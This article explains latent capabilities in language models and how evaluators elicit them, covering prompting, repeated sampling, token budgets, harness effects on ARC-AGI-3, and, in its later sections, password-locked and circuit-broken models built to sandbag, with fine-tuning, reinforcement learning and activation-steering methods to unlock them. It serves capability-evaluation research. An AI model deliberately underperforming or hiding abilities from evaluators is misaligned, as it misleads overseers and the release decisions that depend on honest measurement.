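# Latent capabilities in machine learning models: how hidden abilities are revealed and what counts as having them

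## What is a latent capability?

A latent capability is an ability that a machine learning model does not show in ordinary use but does show after an intervention that seems too small to have taught it. The intervention may be a reworded question, a few worked examples, or a short period of further training. Researchers use the term mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes these models as often having abilities that lie dormant until someone finds a way to bring them out. A model with a dormant ability can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability.

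### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might put nearly all of the probability on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network, which consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes a result on. The weights and some added constants are the model's parameters. The Olmo 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes along with their training data and code, come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

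People don't set a model's parameters by hand, and they can't identify an ability simply by inspecting them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that information is spread so widely across a model's network that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Researchers therefore find out what a model can do mainly by giving it tasks.

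Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce a quantity called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. This is one bit when p is 1/2, three bits when p is 1/8, and close to zero when p is close to 1. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss as the length of a code, meaning the number of bits needed to send the true answer to someone who has a copy of the same model. It uses this to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data.

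Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, a base model may answer it or write five more exam questions, since either is a plausible continuation. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, and it comes in two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss as pretraining to a much smaller collection of prompts with good answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning can therefore act only on answers the model has produced, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on solutions it has never produced.

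*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and its post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, at 45 billion, less than 1% as much. This difference doesn't show that nearly all of the finished model's abilities existed before post-training and were only brought out by it, because token counts measure how much text the model was trained on, not how much it learned from each token. The gap in training time is also smaller. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base-model stages of the 32-billion-parameter version and about nine for post-training, though the nine include repeated runs to find good settings. The boundary between the stages is not sharp either. Before any post-training, they trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material,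 in which they deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare it for post-training.

### From a model to a test score

A user gives a language model a prompt, the text to which the model responds. Software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating this until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and because of it the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. A tester can remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but then sees only one of the many answers the model could have given. The model may also run inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns in which to use them. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a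 system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score depends on the whole test setup, including the prompt, the sampling method and the scoring rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that results for systems with tools and memory may depend substantially on how evaluators set them up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

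Drawing out latent capabilities is called elicitation, which covers any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model is capable of on a task. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves the measured performance below what other methods would reach. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common forms of elicitation. In one, testers write prompts and scaffolds for a "helpful-only" model, one that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. In the other, they fine-tune the model on the task itself.

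Under Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), how hard testers should try depends on the adversary. They should look for the score the model would reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. The European Union's AI Code of Practice sets a similar standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of potential misusers. Neither standard specifies when testers should stop. Google DeepMind concedes in its plan that there will always be some way to improve the score, so there is no clear limit to how much elicitation testers should do.

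### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits, which a score records, from those it possesses. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. Greenblatt and colleagues call a possessed capability hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that brings it out, so the same capability may be hidden from an auditor but plain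 to someone else.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer this as an informal account, and it leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would reveal. A working definition of latent capability must include them, since anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it. The phrase "an intervention that seems too small to have taught it" therefore covers a brief fine-tuning run as well as a prompt. The phrase does not specify how small the intervention must be, and philosophers have proposed stricter tests for having an ability, but it is enough to identify the cases.

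*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Either can cause a failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A system that calculates all three correctly will still fail the item if it is so averse to risk that it takes the certain $10, or so reckless that it takes the 1% chance of $500.

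The two notions need different mathematics. For a capability, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from a standard model of human testing, in which the chance of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

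P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u bound the range that suits the item, and A scales the peak to one (a is also adjusted when the range is narrow). The curve is a hill, with failure when the tendency is too weak or too strong for the item. If u goes to infinity, too much of the tendency does no harm, and the curve becomes the capability curve again.

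Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push six families of language models towards different tendencies, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. This finding concerns induced tendencies and may not hold for every task. Romero and colleagues, describing the same work, single out one propensity, answering beyond one's knowledge, and benchmarks where half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. To measure a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that ability would not limit the score. Elicitation tries to do the reverse, removing the effect of tendencies so that only ability limits the score, but it is much harder to know when that has worked.

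### Three models with one score

Suppose three models each score 10% on the same test of 100 arithmetic word problems. A program marks each answer by looking for a bare number on the last line.

The *unable model* cannot do such problems, apart from ten easy ones. The *misformatted model* works most of them out correctly but usually finishes with a sentence, "so she has forty-two apples left", which the program marks wrong. The *locked model* can do them too, but its developer has trained it to give a weaker model's answers unless a set phrase appears in the prompt. (Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this kind, called password-locked models, to test elicitation methods.)

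The three scores are the same. Comparing which questions each model answered correctly may not help either, if the locked model imitates a weaker model that resembles the unable one. Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one if we compare only demonstrated behaviour. The differences appear when a tester intervenes and measures how the score changes. The figures here are invented for illustration.

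| Intervention | Unable model | Misformatted model | Locked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A prompt that asks for a bare number on the last line | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on five worked solutions | 12% | 85% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 worked solutions | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Changing the prompt identifies the misformatted model, but a tester who read the answers would have noticed the problem sooner. Such faults also occur in real cases. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing the prompt template improved performance more than reinforcement learning did. Donoway and colleagues distinguish learning the format from acquiring the capability, and attribute some of the rapid early improvement in fine-tuning to learning the format alone.

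The five worked solutions distinguish the locked model from the unable one. They contain far too little arithmetic to teach the subject, so they barely improve the unable model's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar pattern. On tasks requiring long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred.

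The unable model also improves when trained on 50,000 solutions, presumably because the training teaches it. A rise in the score is therefore no evidence of a latent capability until one knows how much training it took. A flat score can also mislead. A tester who had only changed the prompt would have concluded that the locked model was unable too. Poor demonstrations might have led to the same mistake, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that frequently incorrect demonstrations left performance below its ceiling, however many were used. Under their definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

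### Why the difference bears on release

The example raises two questions. The first is whether an intervention reveals an ability or teaches it. Five solutions and 50,000 are easy cases, but if 500 solutions took a model from 10% to 60%, we couldn't tell by intuition which had happened. The second is what it means for a model to have an ability that it has not yet shown. If the locked model had the ability before its five solutions, but the unable model did not have it before its 50,000, then having an ability depends on a distinction between kinds of intervention, and anyone who relies on that distinction has to explain where the line falls and why.

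If the test measured help with building a weapon instead of arithmetic, and a score of 10% were low enough to be harmless, a developer deciding whether to release the model would still need to know, at least roughly, whether it had a latent capability to do better. According to *Bits That Count*, a model that already "knows" how to do something dangerous, and merely lacks the right prompt, poses a very different risk from one that lacks the ability. Donoway and colleagues explain that a latent capability may take minimal data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it, whereas teaching a model a new capability sets a higher and more predictable barrier.

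On that reasoning, the unable model is the safest of the three to release, at least against people who cannot afford to train it. The misformatted model is dangerous however it is released, because adding one line to a prompt makes it useful. The locked model's danger depends largely on how it is released. If users can only send prompts through the developer's own service, the ability stays out of reach until somebody finds the phrase or another prompt that unlocks it. Once the parameters are public, anyone can run the short fine-tuning, and Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model.

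The verdict on a model's capabilities can also change after the decision to release it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports numerous cases in which people brought out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and asks evaluators to assess separately whether a system has a propensity to use the capabilities they find. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative margin above it. This advice is sound, but an unlimited margin would rule out models that lack a capability as well as those in which it is latent, so a developer still needs to estimate how far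 a model's real ability could exceed its measured score.

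## How far do prompts, repeated attempts and tools change what a model can do?

Many testers cannot change a model's parameters, but they can change the prompt, the number of answers they sample, the time the model may spend and the software around it. These changes leave the network unaltered, so when one of them turns failure into success, the ability either was already in the model or came from something the tester supplied. A French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies a lot of information. A request to work slowly adds almost none, yet in 2022 one such request raised a model's score on an arithmetic test by 61 percentage points.

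### Step-by-step prompting

Language models of the early 2020s did badly on word problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes how to improve their results by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out before each answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason without examples. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 each problem followed by the words "Let's think step by step", then fed the problem and the model's response back with a second prompt that asked for the final number. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on MultiArith was 33.8% when the examples left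 out the reasoning and 93.0% when they included it.

The usual explanation is that the model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, so if the answer has to come first, the whole calculation must fit into very few passes. When the model writes out an intermediate result, it can read that result while producing later tokens, which splits a long calculation into several short ones. The other wordings that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith fit this explanation, because extra words helped only when they led the model to write out its reasoning. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no added phrase.

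Some of the reported gains came from answer format. In one test, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Adding the step-by-step phrase raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.8% probably means that the model often gave no answer the program could mark. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in plainer words, the score without reasoning was 53.8%. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so format explains little of the arithmetic result.

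The phrase did little for small models and did not raise accuracy on commonsense questions. One would expect this if the phrase brings out an ability that only some models have.

Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning part of training. OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Testers in 2026 therefore rarely need to ask for such reasoning and instead choose how much to allow.

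### Chess in the right notation

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Users soon found that it played good chess. *Debunking the Chessboard* traces the best-known claim, a strength of about 1800 Elo, to a widely shared post by Grant Slatton. (Elo is the standard rating scale for chess players, and 1800 is the level of a strong club player.)

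In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) presented a game to a language model in PGN, the format chess databases use. He wrote a header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, listed the moves so far and let the model predict what came next. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4, a chat model, could not play a full game against him without making a few illegal moves.

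Carlini guessed that the model played good moves because most games people post online are good ones, so predicting the next move usually means predicting a good move. To test this, he constructed absurd but legal sequences of moves that led to positions from chess puzzles. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after these sequences. Carlini suggests that the model may have predicted weak moves because the game looked like one between weak players, or that the strange sequence may have made it worse at tracking the position. Either way, the result is evidence against a rumour that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine, because a conventional engine chooses its move from the current position, and how the game got there should hardly matter.

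In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (November 2024), the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against the chess engine Stockfish on its lowest setting. One model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played far better than all the others. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) called this the one surprise in otherwise predictable results. Dynomight suggested that large base models might be able to play chess until instruction training destroys the ability, or that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have been trained on more chess games. Differences in architecture or competition between kinds of training data might also explain the gap.

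*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises a second round of experiments, in which Dynomight got the chat model GPT-4o to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, mainly by changing the prompt in two ways. The new prompt gave three examples of a position and a legal reply, and it made the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. Repeating the moves put the game back into a form much like the records the model had trained on. Three examples are too few to teach a model chess, so training for conversation had not destroyed the ability, at least in GPT-4o, and the chat format was hiding much of it.

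The training data mattered as well. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Willison quotes, says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison suggests that this is why no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4, so applying it to the other two models is a plausible inference. If this explanation is right, the right notation brings out chess ability only in a model trained on enough chess games.

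Special prompts mattered less for the stronger models. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4 could play legally for a long time without a special prompt in a later trial, although its author remembered the model needing one before. For GPT-3.5, the prompt still made a striking difference. General-purpose language models were still losing some games through illegal moves in 2026.

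### Repeated attempts

Since sampling is random, a second try at a failed problem may succeed. Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.02 of solving a task on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A tester who samples one answer will therefore almost always record a failure, even though a user who samples 100 will probably get a success from the same model. Repetition doesn't raise p, so it can't help where p is zero and barely helps where p is one in a million.

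The p in the formula is the chance of solving one particular problem in a single try, and replacing it with a benchmark's average can greatly overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. With a hundred tries per problem, a model that averages 2% over 100 problems should solve about 87 of them if its chance is 2% on each, but only two if it always solves those two and can never solve the other 98. Whenever problems differ in difficulty for the model, the true figure is lower than the formula gives for the average.

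Repeated attempts also aren't independent if the software always picks the most probable token, because every attempt will then be the same. If the model makes its attempts within one session, it reads its earlier answers and may keep repeating them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers in a run, but ended the run once three answers in a row were equivalent. When the models weren't told whether their answers were right, more than nine in ten runs ended this way on benchmarks of mathematics, medicine and software repair.

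A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can pick out a right answer. In the example above, on average two of the hundred answers are correct, and someone has to find them among the other 98. Checking is easy for a program with a set of tests, or for an attack that either opens a computer system or doesn't, so the 87% success rate can be achieved in practice, but checking answers to a medical question may require a doctor.

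Majority voting needs no checker, because the user takes the most common answer. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, Kojima and colleagues found that voting over several step-by-step answers raised the GSM8K score from 43.0% to 70.1%. But a vote succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right (p = 0.02), every wrong answer must come up less than 2% of the time.

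McFadyen and colleagues ran every model with and without feedback on whether its submissions were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback does give a model information about the answer. Four tries would guarantee success on a question with four options, for example, but McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions from the exam. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous to the models, because it credits a run if any of its answers was right. When only the first or the last answer counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

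Researchers also use large values of k, the number of attempts per problem, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They disagree about what the training added.

### Larger inference budgets

A model can also work longer on a single attempt. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent (a model that acts over many turns through a scaffold) may use on a task, because long runs cost money. Earlier agents lost track of their work after a while and gained nothing from continuing, so the cap did little harm. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, models released since November 2025 do benefit from longer runs.

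AISI and a partner organisation, Irregular, each ran agents on private hacking tasks with far larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run at the full budget cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so an ordinary user could afford the extra ability. AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it could not say exactly how much the scaffold contributed.

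More tokens help because an agent can try another approach when one fails, and because long tasks take many steps even when nothing goes wrong. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

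The token cap also affects forecasts. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the most capable models, this is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours. AISI also estimates that this length grew about 60% faster over the past year with the larger budget than with the smaller one, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

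Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, though the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. They added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that already allows long runs, and 0.3 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

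A score that barely rises with longer runs is still weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, where longer runs gained almost nothing, McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total token budget into ten separate runs. The chance that at least one answer met a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same split gained less than three points, and some of the newest models did worse with it than with one long run. A tester who tried only one way of using the tokens would have misjudged what the models could do on one of the two benchmarks.

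### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can matter more than the budget. One example is the performance of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

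OpenAI had already examined why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. It found that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the text grew past 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. OpenAI then ran the public games with a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised old material (a step called compaction) instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

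*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results on a private set of games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer built for the model. For Astra, these features keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compact long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, but the two scores came from different reasoning settings.

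| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The better results also cost less. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. ARC Prize changed both memory features together, so its figures can't separate their effects. With reasoning effort set to none, there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep, which suggests that compaction caused much of the gap in that row.

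One reading of the gap is that Astra had the ability all along and the Standard harness hid it. ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter adds memory but no information about the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something they rely on. A person who had to forget their thoughts between moves, keeping only a few notes, would also play worse than they could.

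TNW, a technology news site, takes the opposite view in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it requires the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. If choosing what to remember is part of the ability, then 62.7% reflects a real weakness, and 99.9% is the score of Astra together with a memory system that OpenAI's engineers designed.

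TNW's headline is overstated. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, so memory alone does not produce a score near 100%. That comparison is rough, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with its own harness, but the difference is large. Astra also scored far higher than Sol on the Standard harness (62.7% against 7.8%). TNW is right to object to the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models.

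Tools can add more than memory does, because they do part of the task. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote one program to search a maze and another to predict the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. How much of such a result belongs to the model depends on what it means to have an ability. Strands Agents, which makes scaffolding software, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. The higher figure is the vendor's own, and it also combines what the model worked out with what the harness did. More software does not always help, and ARC Prize (2026) describes an entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition that had its best run with all of its extra software switched off.

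The higher of Astra's two scores is more relevant to a decision about release, because users get the memory features along with the model. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. If ARC Prize had run only the Standard harness, readers could have mistaken 62.7% for the limit of what Astra could do on these games.

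## Can fine-tuning recover an ability that was hidden on purpose?

When a new prompt or harness raises a model's score, testers still don't know how much higher the score could go. If a method fails, they can't tell whether it was too weak or the model never had the ability. Researchers avoid both problems by hiding an ability themselves. They train a capable model to perform poorly unless it is given a key, then try to restore its performance without the key. Since they know how well the model performs with the key, they can calculate what share of the hidden performance each method recovers. Natural cases rarely allow this calculation, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few.

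*Password-locked models*, an early post from Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models. One is to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying", and the other is to find out how well an organisation could hide its model's capabilities.

### Building a lock

Greenblatt and colleagues made a locked model by training one network to answer in two ways. They first trained a capable model further on a task, which gave them a *strong policy* (a policy is a way of responding to prompts). They then trained a weaker model to imitate the strong policy, so that it would at least attempt the task, and called the result the *weak policy*. Finally they went back to the original capable model and trained it on both kinds of answer:

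- for a prompt x, the weak policy's answer to x;
- for the password, then x, then the password again, the strong policy's answer to x.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples had other text in its place, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This taught the model to respond to the password itself and not to any odd sentence around the problem.

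The locked model's score with the password is the ceiling. An elicitation method may use the locked model but not the password, and it succeeds fully if it reaches the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks. (The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters.)

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Demonstrations used to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
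| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations by GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key |

They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final scoring, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers.

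### How many demonstrations it takes

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often nearly enough to recover the hidden ability, and training on 512 was not much better than training on four. Training on so few demonstrations must have worked by changing which of its two ways of answering the model used.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice questions needed hundreds of examples because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. If the model assigns equal probability to all four options, the letter supplies only two bits. The model can also memorise that the answer to a particular question is C without using its knowledge of the subject. A correct program contains many tokens, and a model can hardly fit them all without writing competent code.

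When explaining programming mistakes, the model stayed well below the ceiling, however many demonstrations it received. The strong policy for this task had learned to imitate the reference explanations and then surpassed them through reinforcement learning, so training on the references taught the model to write worse explanations than it was capable of. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on the strong policy's own explanations instead, it came very close to the ceiling.

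Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, had a similar effect. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, probably because its errors were hard to imitate, but they often remained far below the ceiling. Anthropic had tested whether Claude 3 could help with weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

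Training on one subject also helped to unlock others. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one area, such as algebra, recovered as much performance overall as 512 drawn from every area. The effect was usually strong among the multiple-choice subjects too, though it varied. Training on either programming or mathematics helped to unlock the other. A tester could therefore unlock a dangerous subject by training the model on a harmless one, if the same lock covers both.

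Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether unlocking spreads between subjects only because they share a password. They gave each subject its own password, and unlocking spread about as well as before. The test is imperfect because these locks worked less well, with higher scores when the password was missing and lower scores when it was present. Locking also spread between subjects. When they left one subject out of the locking data, the model still hid its ability in that subject, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as usual.

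### Rewards without demonstrations

If a model is better at a task than any available expert, nobody can write good demonstrations, but someone may still be able to check its answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several kinds of reinforcement learning. In the simplest, called expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program picked the 64 best attempts, and the model trained on those. They repeated this 50 times.

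Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because Pythia-1B is so weak there that a model imitating it rarely produces a correct solution to reinforce. With 640 attempts per round, a success rate of one in 100 yields about six correct solutions to train on each round, while a rate of one in 100,000 would most likely yield none in all 50 rounds. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models to produce nearly random tokens, and reinforcement learning could not recover the good behaviour in those models.

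A few mediocre demonstrations can give reinforcement learning a better starting point. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on some answers from a mid-sized model before applying reinforcement learning, the locked model often reached a high score in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that a tester who can reliably check answers can often draw out better performance than the best available demonstrations show.

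### Circuit-broken models

Hofstätter and colleagues tried to make a lock that is harder to undo. Password-locking trains only the model's output, so the computation behind the good answers may change little. To make their *circuit-broken* models, they also altered the network's internal computation.

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how to build a circuit-broken model. The researcher first trains an ordinary password lock. A second round of training then changes the middle layers so that, whenever the password is missing, the residual stream points in a direction unlike the one it had before this round. The later layers then receive input unlike what they learned to work with.

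Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to unlock these models. Activation steering changes the residual stream while the model runs but leaves its parameters alone. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

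The success of prompting is surprising, since a password lock is supposed to withstand every prompt but one, though Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that they made no special effort to protect their own locks against jailbreaks. Success also depends heavily on the choice of prompt. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts on one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models. Accuracy was 27% when the prompt included five solved examples, and 61% when the model's reply was started with a short phrase that committed it to the correct answer.

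### Editing activations instead of parameters

Two papers from 2026 dispute the finding that steering fails, and a third combines edits to the network with training. The first is by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They record the residual stream with and without the password and take the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction v, scaled to length one, that runs from the locked state to the unlocked state. The usual form of steering adds some multiple of v to the residual stream h. Reference-grafting instead fixes the position along v at a chosen value t:

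h → h − (h·v)v + tv.

The middle term removes whatever position h had along v, and the last term puts in the average position of the unlocked state.

The exact value matters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the locked state was at −28 along v and the unlocked state at +68. As Le and colleagues moved the position from one to the other, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way (near +31), and then levelled off. A common kind of steering sets the position to zero, which is only 29% of the way. On this model, it recovered about a third of the hidden performance on average, and the results varied greatly between runs.

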